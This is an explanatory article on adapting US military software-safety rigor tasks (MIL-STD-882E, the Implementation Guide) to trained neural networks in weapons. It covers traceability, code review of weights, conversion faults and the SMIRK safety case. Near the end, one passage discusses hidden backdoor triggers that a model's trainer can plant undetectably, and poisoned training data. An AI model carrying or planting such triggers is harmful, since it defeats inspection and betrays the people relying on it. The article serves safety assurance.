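# Replacing code-level safety rigor tasks for trained neural networks in weapons

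## Level of rigor in weapon software safety

Level of rigor (LOR) is the depth and breadth of analysis and verification that the US Department of Defense requires for software whose failure could kill people or destroy equipment. Safety engineers assign this software to one of four levels, from LOR-1, the strictest, to LOR-4, the lightest. Each level has a list of reviews, analyses and tests, and the boards that review a weapon's safety expect to see records of them. At LOR-1, the work extends to the source code.

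This method was developed for programs that people write line by line. Weapons developers now also use neural networks, whose behavior comes from training on examples. The source code of such a network contains the arithmetic that runs it, but no rules for telling a tank from a bus. Possible replacements for the code-level tasks depend on what those tasks are for and how they are used in approving a weapon.

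### Severity without a failure rate

The governing standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. For most hazards, engineers first rate how bad a mishap could be, using four categories. "Catastrophic" means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more; "negligible" means, at worst, an injury that causes no lost working day or a loss under $100,000. They then rate how likely the mishap is and use a matrix to classify the risk as high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic mishap that will probably happen sometime in the life of an item is a high risk. If a design change makes it improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, the risk drops to medium.

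The likelihood half of this works for hardware because engineers can count how often a part has failed, such as how many of thousands of identical valves have stuck. A weapon's software usually has no comparable population because developers write it for one application. Its faults also don't come from wear. The same input in the same state tends to produce the same wrong output on every copy, and the program may run for years before it receives that input. The Department of Defense therefore describes estimating the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" and rules out basing the estimate on historical data.

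In place of likelihood, engineers rate how much control the software has over hazardous hardware. There are five software control categories:

- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and nobody and nothing else has a planned way to detect an error and step in before the mishap.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Displays that call for immediate operator action also belong here.
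- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that some other control entity must complete, and redundant, independent protections exist for each hazardous condition.
- Category 4, influential: the software supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- Category 5: the software has no safety impact.

Crossing the control category with the severity of the harm gives the software criticality index. Table V of the standard sets out the combinations.

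| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the minimum work a program must do. The right-hand column below comes from Table VI of the standard, which covers programs that do not complete that work.

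| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk on record if tasks are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements, architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

Code analysis appears in only one row. The matrix resembles the hardware risk matrix, but the department states explicitly that it does not assess risk. An index of 1 means that engineers must examine the software most closely because a failure would cause serious harm and little else would prevent it. The index does not indicate that the software is likely to fail.

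### One assignment: the delivery robot

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy, Sivapragasam, and Edwards (2021) tried the method on a fictional system whose technology they modeled on research under way at several naval commands. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, a Navy weapon-safety office, funded the work.

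Two identical robots each carry a package to the same recipient, riding part of the way on pickup trucks and then walking. They follow preset waypoints by satellite navigation until, at a certain distance from the recipient, a switching function hands all navigation to the "seeker", a convolutional neural network (a type of network suited to images). The seeker searches color and infrared pictures for the recipient's side profile and steers toward that person. Rain, traffic and buildings may be in view, along with passers-by who look very similar to the recipient from the side. The training data includes some real photographs of recipients, but most of the profiles and all of the background clutter are synthetic. The packages are hazardous and valuable, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The scenario clearly resembles a guided weapon closing on its target, and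 the paper's advice is for people who assess weapons.

To rate the recognition function, an engineer starts with a functional hazard analysis, listing each of the system's functions and working out what happens if it is absent, malfunctions, or occurs out of sequence or at the wrong time. If recognition malfunctions, the robot may walk up to a stranger and hand over the package. The worst consequence sets the severity, which here is catastrophic. The function fits control category 1, autonomous control, because in this scenario the network alone handles the final approach and nobody confirms its choice. Catastrophic severity with autonomous control gives index 1, which means LOR-1.

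Giving a supervisor a few seconds to stop the robot would move the function to category 2, but the index would still be 1. The index changes to 2 only at category 3, and the standard then no longer requires code analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend designs that move toward category 3.

They also report that this half of the method needs no change, since a function gets the same severity, control category and index whether it runs on a neural network or on hand-written code. The problems are in the tasks that the index then requires.

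### The standard, the Handbook and the Implementation Guide

Table V covers each index in one sentence. The requirement that the program "shall perform analysis of requirements, architecture, design, and code" does not specify which analyses are acceptable, who should perform them, or what records to keep. For these details, a note under the table refers engineers to a NATO publication and to the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010).

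The Handbook gives guidance on meeting the standard's software requirements, and it predates the edition it is now used with. Its rigor tasks are spread across several sections, with the choice of level under planning, code-level analysis under detailed design, and structural coverage (how much of the program the tests exercised) under testing. *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide* (Smith, 2017), a set of conference slides by a Booz Allen Hamilton consultant, reported that this made it hard for programs new to software safety to extract the tasks from the Handbook's 344 pages. These programs typically copied the standard's short table into their safety plans and did not specify the evidence that each task should produce.

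The remedy was the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), usually known as the Implementation Guide. It divides the work into 13 process tasks, from the first management plan to support of the fielded weapon, and its Appendix A lists the level-of-rigor (LOR) tasks in one numbered table. The Guide uses the criticality index as the level of rigor, so index 1 is LOR-1, index 2 is LOR-2, and so on.

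Each row of Appendix A lists an activity, the primary and supporting roles, the levels at which the activity applies, and the document or other artifact it must produce. "R" means the activity is required at that level, "AD" means the decision is left to the customer or the contract, and "PR" marks a prerequisite that applies at every level. Smith gives the example of DP-11, the eleventh activity of the design phase, which is to analyze all safety functional threads, roughly the paths through the software that carry out a safety function. It is required only at LOR-1. Smith also gives counts for the October 2017 edition.

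| Group of activities | Rows |
|---|---|
| Acquirer (the government office buying the weapon) | 7 |
| System safety engineering | 22 |
| Requirements phase | 11 |
| Design phase | 13 |
| Coding phase | 15 |
| Test phase | 23 |
| Life-cycle support | 12 |
| Total | 103 |

Of these 103 activities, 49 form a baseline that applies regardless of level. Beyond the baseline, there are 27 activities at LOR-4, 38 at LOR-3, 49 at LOR-2 and 54 at LOR-1. LOR-1 therefore has only five more activities than LOR-2, but the number of activities is a poor measure of labor because a single one can take weeks of reading code.

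Revision B of the Guide followed in March 2018, with the section on code-level analysis reworked after a review by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. According to its revision history, the technical content did not change, so Smith's counts should still hold. Revision B and version 1.0 of the Handbook appear to be the latest public versions, although Smith promised in the slides that the Guide would be updated annually as required.

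The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E, and catalogues still listed it as the current issue in mid-2026. In *MIL-STD-882E*, two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), connected Change 1 with the department's plan for reducing civilian harm and reported that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. A revision F would follow only if a joint working group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. The other options included cancelling the standard in favor of a non-government one.

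### Tailoring the table

The developer may adapt the 103-row task table to the criticality, complexity and constraints of the weapon, and includes its version as an appendix to the safety program plan it writes. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities require the developer to explain and justify every departure, and both the acquirer and the program's system safety working group must approve it. They also strongly recommend that the acquirer obtain the agreement of the review authorities. Otherwise, a review board may first learn of a missing task at the final review and can still object to it then.

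The 2016 edition said that programs should tailor the table. Since 2017, the Guide has said only that they may, and only if the acquirer and developer both approve the result. Smith lists this as one of that year's two critical changes. The Guide acknowledges that budgets and schedules may influence what a program cuts, but says that cuts made for that reason will probably add safety risk or at least make approval harder.

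A program would need formal approval, under the policy of its military department or agency, to change the standard's own definitions or matrices, such as the control categories or Table V.

Tailoring is the obvious way for a program to replace a code-level task with something better suited to a neural network. The program would have to justify the replacement to the same people who approve any other change. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, neither the program nor the approvers had any guidance on safety analysis of machine learning in 2021.

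### When tasks remain undone

MIL-STD-882E also allows a program to leave tasks out without a substitute. Under Table VI, if the tasks for an index 1 function are "unspecified or incomplete", the program must record that function's contribution to system risk as high. The program manager then decides, in writing, either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept a high risk. A separate Pentagon instruction (DoDI 5000.02 in the 2012 text) determines which official may accept it. A representative of the weapon's users must formally concur before any high or serious risk is accepted, and the risk must be accepted before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

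A rule sets the rating without any measurement. The hardware matrix shows how severe this rule is. There, a catastrophic mishap counts as a high risk only if it will probably happen at least sometime in the life of an item, so the program in effect has to treat an unexamined autonomous function as if the catastrophe were expected. Ignorance therefore counts against the developer, which seems right.

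Completing the tasks does not produce a failure rate either. The Department of Defense claims only that they reduce the number of things in the software that could contribute to a hazard and raise confidence that it will perform as specified. Engineers must still include their findings in the risk assessment for the whole system.

Table VI applies when a program fails to specify or complete a task. This condition is the weak point for neural networks, because it does not cover a task that engineers completed but learned nothing from. A team could review every line of the code around the robot's image network, file the report and mark the row complete without learning anything about whom the network will recognize. A careful review board might well object, but Table VI contains no rule to support the objection.

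### Weights, training and inference code

A neural network is at bottom a long calculation. An image enters as a grid of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. In one common design the function replaces negative results with zero, so that the unit's output is

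output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, and the w's and b belong to the unit. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer delivers a score, for instance for how well the person in the picture matches the recipient. The w's and b's are the network's weights. Image networks commonly have millions of them.

A training program sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random. It runs a labeled picture through the network, compares the score with the correct answer, calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this with more pictures many thousands of times. The developers choose the pictures, the arrangement of the layers and the measure of error, but they do not choose the weights by hand or assign a meaning to any of them.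 Usually, no single weight could be labeled "height" or "beard".

The inference code is the program that loads the trained weights and carries out the multiplications. It is ordinary software, often fairly short, that engineers can trace, review and test. But the same code will recognize a particular person, a truck or a ship depending on which weights it loads.

Developers usually freeze a network before release by stopping training and fixing the weights. Further training changes what the network does without changing the source code, and test results for the old weights may not be valid for the new ones. A frozen file of weights can have a version number and go under configuration control, like any other part of the weapon. Retraining is then a proposed change to the system, which safety engineers assess under the Implementation Guide. The invented robots follow this practice only in part.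 One network adjusts their speed and direction so that both packages arrive at the same moment, because the recipient will not wait for the second, and this network receives updates in real time. The image network is easier to freeze because it learns its side profiles in advance.

Freezing the network gives engineers a fixed object to test, but not one they can understand from inspection. Nagy and Sivapragasam list several open questions, including what design or code analysis could mean when the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works. They expected that full LOR-1 work on such a function would likely prove impossible. This was an informed expectation that they had not yet tested, because their sandbox was still under construction when they wrote.

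## Requirements traceability for learned behavior

Traceability is a record of the links between a weapon's hazards, requirements, design, code and tests. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities require the links to run both ways. An engineer should be able to start from a hazard and find the requirement that controls it, the part of the design that carries out the requirement, the code, and the test that checks it, and should also be able to trace any test or piece of code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

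Six rows of the Implementation Guide's Appendix A build this chain.

| Task | What it links or checks | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| RP-5 | Safety requirements to hazards | All four |
| RP-6 | Safety requirements to the lower-level requirements derived from them | All four |
| DP-7 | Safety requirements to the system and software architecture | All four |
| IP-8 | Code to safety-related design requirements | LOR-3 to LOR-1 |
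| TP-10 | Each safety requirement to a test case, and each test case back to a requirement | LOR-2 and LOR-1 |
| TP-12 | Whether every requirement has a test, including tests of abnormal inputs and failures | LOR-2 and LOR-1 |

At LOR-2 and LOR-3, a program can skip line-by-line code review, but IP-8 still requires it to link the code to requirements.

The Guide also schedules a final check of the whole chain before software testing and code-level analysis. Without this check, a requirement that has dropped out of the chain may go untested, or the program may have to test it separately and late.

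### The chain for the delivery robot

Some of the delivery robot's requirements are easy to trace. For example, the switching function must hand navigation to the seeker at a set distance from the recipient. An engineer can split this into smaller requirements: read the position, calculate the distance, compare it with the set value, transfer control, and report a failed transfer. Each takes a few lines of code and can have its own test. The Guide gives a similar example, a system that must start up in a known safe state. Engineers can break that requirement down once they have defined the start-up steps and identified the unsafe states.

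The requirement "Recognize the recipient" can also be traced at first. Under RP-5, it links to the hazard of delivery to the wrong person. But RP-6 then calls for lower-level requirements, and the trace breaks there. A programmer writing a recognizer by hand would have to decide, for instance, what range of heights to accept and how closely the outline of the nose must match, and each decision could become a requirement. The seeker's developers made no such decisions because they trained it on labeled profiles.

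The Guide classes a requirement such as "Issue Fire Command" as contributing to risk, and calls for the lower-level requirements derived from it to reduce that risk. "Recognize the recipient" also contributes to risk, but nobody has written the lower-level requirements that should reduce it.

An engineer can still satisfy DP-7 by linking the requirement to the seeker in the architecture. IP-8 is harder to satisfy. A link from the inference code to "recognize the recipient" would be just as valid if the network recognized trucks. A link to the weIghts file is more specific, but it has to point to the whole file because no one can identify a group of weights that implements this requirement.

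A set of labeled photographs can serve as the test for TP-10. But without lower-level requirements, every photograph traces back to the same sentence, so the chain doesn't show whether the photographs cover the dangerous cases. One entry is also enough to meet TP-12's first condition, that each requirement has a test.

### The argument from missing specification

The case against tracing requirements into a network has three premises:

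1. Traceability should show that the software implements every safety requirement, and that it implements nothing else.
2. Showing this takes an implementation made up of units whose meaning engineers can state separately.
3. A network's weights do not form such units.

The first half of premise 1 comes directly from the Guide. The "nothing else" half is an inference from several tasks. IP-8 traces code back to requirements, and at LOR-1, DP-12 also requires engineers to verify that every variable and functional statement in safety-critical code has a predefined behavior that serves its objective. Both halves apply to the seeker because it is at LOR-1.

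An example from the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows why the second half matters. A system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. In a hand-written program, a rule about snow would be a line of code with no requirement behind it, and an honest attempt at IP-8 would expose it.

Only the "nothing else" half of Premise 2 holds. Engineers can trace a requirement to a whole component, as they would for a purchased camera, and then test whether the component meets it. That link is worth keeping for a network. When the developer retrains the seeker, the link from the new weights file to the hazard shows which analyses and tests to repeat. But it shows only which component performs the function, not how, so the reliance on snow would go unnoticed.

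Premise 3 is an empirical claim that research could weaken. If someone found a group of units in the seeker that responded strongly to beards, they would still have to show that the group did nothing else and that no other part of the network also handled beards. Even then, they could not trace the group to a requirement, because nobody had specified that beards should count.

The gap therefore begins in the specification, before training sets the weights. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in machine learning generally, developers train a system on examples of a task and "the objectives are not directly defined". The National Academies report treats the data itself as the specification, which is incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on assuming smoothness, roughly that an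 input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms struggle to meet this condition. The report says that requirements tracing and other traditional checks may not be sufficient for such components.

Large conventional programs probably have nominal links too, created when someone fills in the matrix shortly before a review and links each requirement to an entire file. This weakens any claim that neural networks lose something every other program had. But a reviewer who doubts a link in ordinary code can open the file, check whether the code does what the requirement asks, and have the link corrected. A reviewer could not resolve the same doubt about a neural network by reading a file of weights.

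### Tracing to data and test results

If the data is the specification, engineers can trace requirements through it. They first turn the safety requirement into performance requirements, which set measurable limits on error, and robustness requirements, which list the variations across which those limits must hold. From these they derive data requirements, such as which people, distances and weather the pictures must include. They then report test results for slices of the data, which are subsets that share a condition, such as pictures taken in rain. AMLAS, a process by McDermid and colleagues for assuring machine-learning components, sets out these steps in this order.

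More recent work adds detail to the middle of the chain. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats each data requirement as testable and notes that developers must often define qualities such as fairness over data rather than code. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) describes a template that gives each data requirement an identifier, lists the evidence to collect for it, and links it to a system-level goal and to related items in the data. The template is close to what the Guide calls for, with data in place of code.

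For the delivery robot, the chain might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

- Safety requirement: the robot gives the package to nobody but the recipient.
- Performance requirement: the seeker accepts a stranger in at most 0.1 percent of encounters.
- Robustness requirement: the same limit holds separately for strangers who resemble the recipient from the side, including in rain.
- Data requirement: the test data contains at least 2,000 encounters with look-alikes, 400 of them in rain.

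| Slice (invented data) | Encounters | Strangers accepted | Rate | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strangers | 20,000 | 14 | 0.07% | Met |
| Look-alikes | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% | Not met |
| Look-alikes in rain | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | Not met |

The seeker passes on average but fails on the people it is most likely to confuse with the recipient. An engineer can trace the failed rows back through the robustness requirement to the hazard. The developer can then add look-alikes to the training data, retrain, and repeat every row with the new weights. The requirement has to specify whether the limit applies to the average or to each slice, because the result depends on it.

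The people training the network also need to see the top of the traceability chain. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), they are often not told the system's context and requirements. A developer who knew only the overall limit could report 0.07 percent and consider the job finished.

A program could write this into its tailored task table by leaving RP-5 and DP-7 unchanged, using the performance and robustness requirements as the output of RP-6, and using IP-8 to link each version of the weights to its training data and data requirements. Appendix A has no row for training data, so the change would need the usual approval for tailoring.

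This chain replaces only part of what a trace into code provides. People have to choose the slices, so a condition nobody thinks of, such as snow, will have no slice. The chain can therefore support the claim that the network meets its stated requirements, but not that it does nothing else.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete chain of this kind for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. SMIRK also has a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A run-time monitor, which includes a second network, blocks pictures that differ too much from the training data. SMIRK brakes if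 the first network detects a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the picture. The operational design domain is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues' top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They split it into one requirement on missed pedestrians and another on braking for anything else, which they call ghost braking. Below these two are six requirements on performance and four on robustness. A matrix links ten of the twelve to requirements on the data. The other two, on misses in consecutive images and on processing speed, have no such link.

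One path through the matrix starts with the requirement to recognize pedestrians whatever their appearance. Reviewers added this requirement during a formal inspection of the specification, a conventional safety activity that worked here without anyone examining the network's weights. The requirement is linked to a data requirement for pictures of every type of pedestrian in the domain, which is linked in turn to separate test results for men, women and children.

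Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on 208,884 pictures that the developers had not used. They concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The table gives four of the results.

| Requirement | Limit in the results | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
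| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeds the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The monitor also rejects some detections of real pedestrians, which raises misses within 50 meters about eighteenfold, though they stay under the limit for misses.

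The trace breaks in the last row. The specification requires 99 percent of sequences to have no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may fail, but the results use a limit of 3 percent. The measured failure rate of 2.3 percent meets the limit in the results but not the one in the specification. Perhaps someone revised the number in only one place. Traceability reviews exist to catch this sort of error, which is unrelated to neural networks.

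The monitor also adds far more misses for one of the three figures in the test pictures than for the other two. With the monitor on, the number of missed pictures rises from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child, but from 54 to 2,600 for the male construction worker. His clothes probably look too different from the casual and business clothes in the training data. All the additional misses are within 50 meters. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the pictures at that range. On that estimate, the worker's miss rate there is roughly 8 or 9 percent, which is above the 7 percent limit if the limit applies to each figure's slice of the data.

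Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, the slice they considered most troublesome. The worker's results appear under "males", so readers can't see from the label what was unusual about him. SMIRK stopped in time in all four of the main simulated drives that featured him, so the blocked pictures did not lead to a collision there.

The network is also weak at detecting pedestrians who are partly outside the picture. It finds 84 percent of them on its own and 78 percent with the monitor. No separate limit applies to these pedestrians, and they appear in only 1,031 pictures, so they have little effect on the overall average. The team recorded the weakness in its log of erroneous behavior.

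The car using SMIRK also hit the pedestrian in two of 25 simulated drives. In one, the person started 20 meters ahead and ran toward the car, which was traveling at 16 meters per second and had barely slowed when it hit them. SMIRK had braked at the first possible moment, as it did in every drive. The requirement is to start braking, so it counts as met. The team took the 93 percent limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and system tests. A weapons program would have to justify its own limit based on the severity of its hazard, and MIL-STD-882E has no table that converts one into the other.

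SMIRK's data is weakest in its negative examples, which are pictures of things other than pedestrians that the network should ignore. The specification lists 20 data requirements, but the matrix has no column for the one that calls for both positive and negative examples. In the simulator, nothing appears on the road unless someone scripts it, and SMIRK's negative examples were mostly empty roads and simple shapes such as cylinders. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify negative examples for simulated data is an open question. The delivery robot's developers would face the same question because all of their background clutter is synthetic.

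## Code review when the logic is in the weights

Four tasks in Appendix A of the Implementation Guide require engineers to read safety-critical code closely. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities require these tasks only at LOR-1.

| Task | What engineers do | Record |
|---|---|---|
| DP-11 | Follow each safety functional thread, check that all its paths reach the desired outcome, and look for dead code and unwanted entry or exit points | Thread analysis |
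| DP-12 | Check that every variable and functional statement has a predefined behavior that serves its objective | Behavioral review |
| IP-7 | Walk through the code in detail | Code-level review |
| IP-11 | Inspect the code for ways it could contribute to a fault | Code-level analysis for fault management |

In a walkthrough, the programmer typically takes colleagues through the code and explains it. An inspection is more formal, with a checklist and a record of each defect.

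One of the delivery robot's threads runs from the camera picture to the steering command. The code might resize the picture, pass it to the network, compare each person's score with a threshold and steer toward whoever scores above it. An engineer doing DP-11 would ask what happens if the camera delivers no picture, if nobody scores above the threshold, or if two people do. A programmer could easily forget the case of two people, and the engineer can find that omission without knowing anything about the weights. The engineer has much less to follow inside the network, because the inference code typically runs the same loops in the same order for every picture, so the recipient and a stranger produce the same thread.

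The result of DP-12 depends on whether the weights count as code or data. If they are code, the team has to state a predefined behavior for each of several million numbers, which it cannot do. If they are data, the task doesn't apply to them. Engineers have long treated tables of constants in weapon software as data, but a reviewer can check an entry in a firing table against a calculation or a range trial, and has nothing comparable to check a weight against.

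The team also has to decide which modules to review. Under the Guide, analysts identify the safety functions, tag the modules that implement them and set objectives, such as checking the equations. The inference code clearly needs review. The training program and the tool that converts the weights for the weapon's processor are easier to leave out because neither is installed in the weapon. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards list whether training code needs rigor as an open question. It probably does, at least for the parts whose faults end up in the weights.

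### The reviewer's questions

Subtask 9.4 of the Guide lists 16 questions for the review, which the table below groups into 12 rows. "Yes" means a reviewer can answer the question, whatever the answer is. The entries are inferences from how each part works and assume frozen weights.

| Question | Inference code | Training and conversion tools | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the module header identify the code as safety-critical? | Yes | Yes, if the team tags the tools | Yes, through a label and version number |
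| Does the code correctly implement the intended function and the requirements? | Yes, by comparison with the network's equations | Yes, step by step | No, because nobody wrote the rules that the weights should follow |
| Are timing and sequence correct? | Yes | Yes, for the order of steps | Not applicable: the inference code sets the order |
| Is the logic accurate and as simple as necessary? | Yes | Yes | No, because a reader cannot follow the logic or tell how many weights the task needs |
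| Does the code account for normal and off-nominal inputs? | Yes, for faults such as an empty picture | Yes, for faults such as a missing label | No, because no separate rule covers an unfamiliar scene |
| Do variables and files have adequate protection? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through access controls and a checksum |
| Does the code handle faults and exceptions? | Yes | Yes | Not applicable: other code must do this |
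| Is there dead code or unintended functionality? | Yes | Yes | Partly: some dead units are provable, but unintended functions have no separate lines |
| Could parallel processing, shared data or deadlocks cause errors? | Yes | Yes | Not applicable to a fixed file |
| Can corrupted data lead to wrong decisions? | Yes, by tracing unchecked data | Yes, in the same way | Partly, by changing weights and measuring the effect |
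| Are the interfaces compatible? | Yes | Yes | Partly: layer sizes are visible, but the expected color order is not |
| Is safety code separate from other code? | Yes | Yes | Partly: the file can be separate, but functions inside one network may share weights |

In the weights column, every plain "yes" concerns the file rather than the network's ability to recognize the recipient. A file with the right version number, a valid checksum and strict access controls could still contain a network that accepts everyone as the recipient.

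### Faults in inference code and tools

A network's weights are fitted to images prepared in the same way as the training images. Some image libraries store each pixel's colors in the order red, green, blue, while others use blue, green, red. If the training program uses one order and the inference code the other, the network receives red as blue, and the software still runs without an error message. A similar fault occurs when training uses brightness values from 0 to 1 and the weapon supplies values from 0 to 255. The network may still get many images right after a color mix-up, so testers could blame the lower accuracy on the training. Each program may be correct on its own, so the reviewer has to read the training and inference code together.

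A mismatch can also start outside the code. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example of a camera that points in a different direction on the vehicle than it did when collecting training data. They consider differences between the test environment and the vehicle an even greater concern for machine learning than for ordinary programs.

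Labels are another source of error. A network that distinguishes several kinds of vehicle returns a row of scores, and a separate list assigns a name to each position in the row. If the developer adds a class and retrains but ships the old list, the weapon may report a bus as a tank even though the weights and the arithmetic are correct.

Converting the weights to a smaller number format also adds faults. Developers commonly train with 32-bit numbers, but a small processor may run faster with 8-bit integers. A simple conversion tool finds the largest weight in a layer, ignoring sign, divides it by 127 to get a step size, and stores every other weight as the nearest whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 6.35, the step is 0.05, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10 and a weight of 0.02 becomes zero. One unusually large weight can therefore cause many small ones to be rounded to zero.

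The tool also needs a range for the values passed between layers. Engineers often set this range by running sample images through the network, and the converted network cuts off any value outside it. If all the infrared samples came from cool nights, a hot afternoon could produce values outside the range. A reviewer can find this problem by checking where the samples came from.

Engineers can check the conversion by running the same pictures through the network before and after it. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 includes a similar technique, back-to-back comparison between a design model and the code. Salay and Czarnecki rate this technique as not applicable to machine learning. Their rating seems too strict for conversion, where the original network is an obvious reference. The comparison should count changed decisions as well as changed scores, since even a drop from 0.803 to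 0.797 crosses a threshold of 0.8. A match shows only that the converted network behaves like the original, including its mistakes.

Memory faults can also corrupt the weights. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) classes a similar case, a random change to a connection in a working network, as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. It distinguishes such faults from those specific to machine learning, which arise in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. An engineer doing IP-11 can check whether the inference code verifies the weights when it loads them and again during operation.

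### What inspection of the weights can find

A reviewer, or more realistically a script, can check a weights file for invalid numbers and for layers of the wrong size. It can also identify some dead units. Suppose a unit in the first layer receives three pixel values between 0 and 1, and has weights of 0.4, −0.9 and 0.2 and a constant b of −0.7. Its sum is highest when the pixels with positive weights are at 1 and the other is at 0:

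0.4 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1

A unit that replaces negative sums with zero will output zero for every possible picture if its weights keep the sum from ever being positive. Such a unit is much like dead code, and a reviewer can prove from the weights alone that its output is always zero. Other units may output zero for every test picture but respond to an untested one, so deleting them could change what the network does in use.

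Even if a team worked out what a network's weights meant, it might have to start again after retraining. When a programmer changes ten lines of an ordinary program, reviewers can concentrate on those lines and whatever depends on them, but retraining a whole network usually changes most of its weights. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data, because several good solutions with very different structures may exist. Two versions may therefore behave alike but differ internally, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

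### Unintended functionality

In a hand-written program, unintended functionality might be a maintenance command that someone forgot to remove, and a programmer can delete its lines. The bear detector's reliance on snow is harder to remove because the weights that respond to snow may also respond to white fur, and changing them could affect the detector's results on other pictures.

Salay and Czarnecki also count passing a test for the wrong reason as unintended functionality. They propose requiring engineers to analyze the test results and confirm why the component passed or failed. If the component correctly identified a bear in snow, engineers would need evidence that the bear itself influenced the answer. They would have to be able to explain individual outputs, for instance with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the result.

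The requirement also depends on people agreeing on which reasons are acceptable. A network might use a road as evidence that a distant shape is a truck, as a human observer would. This cue could help in most scenes but fail when the truck is in a field, so someone has to decide whether to allow it.

Someone can also plant unintended functionality in a model deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a trigger in them that no feasible inspection, even of the weights, would detect.

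A program that buys a trained network therefore cannot rely on inspection to rule out hidden behavior planted by a capable and hostile supplier. More skilled reviewers or a longer review would not necessarily help. A clean inspection report is weak evidence when the buyer doubts the supplier. The result does not mean that hidden triggers are common or that accidental faults are equally hard to find.

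The buyer can ask for the training data, the training code and a record of the settings as well as the weights. It can then review how the supplier made the network or train a new one under its own control, although the new network could still learn a hidden trigger from poisoned training data. A contract that delivers only weights and inference code lets the buyer do neither, even if every line of the code is open to review. The same concern applies to public networks that developers download and train further.

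### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

Research on ISO 26262 is the closest civil precedent for deciding which rigor tasks still work. The standard assigns automotive safety integrity levels from A (lightest) to D (strictest) and recommends software techniques for each. Like the weapon tasks, it relies on rigorous software development and does not require a measured failure rate for software.

Salay and colleagues went through the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard. They assumed that machine learning would be used only inside individual components, with conventional code connecting them. They sorted the 34 techniques that apply to individual components into three categories.

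| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OK | Works without modification | Analysis of boundary values |
| Adapt | Works after some change | Walkthrough |
| N/A | Applies only to code | Using each variable name for one purpose |

About 40 percent of the techniques fell into the last category, so about 60 percent carried over in some form, which is more than readers might expect from the weights column above. Most of the techniques that work without modification are black-box, meaning they use only a component's inputs and outputs. Fault injection is an exception because engineers can break connections or change weights and observe the effect.

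The 60 percent figure is probably too high for LOR-1 work. Walkthrough counts as adaptable, but adapting it would require making the network readable, which is still an unsolved problem. The highly recommended techniques that carried over unmodified also applied mostly at the lower integrity levels. A count of techniques gives a naming rule the same weight as a detailed inspection, although losing the inspection probably matters much more.

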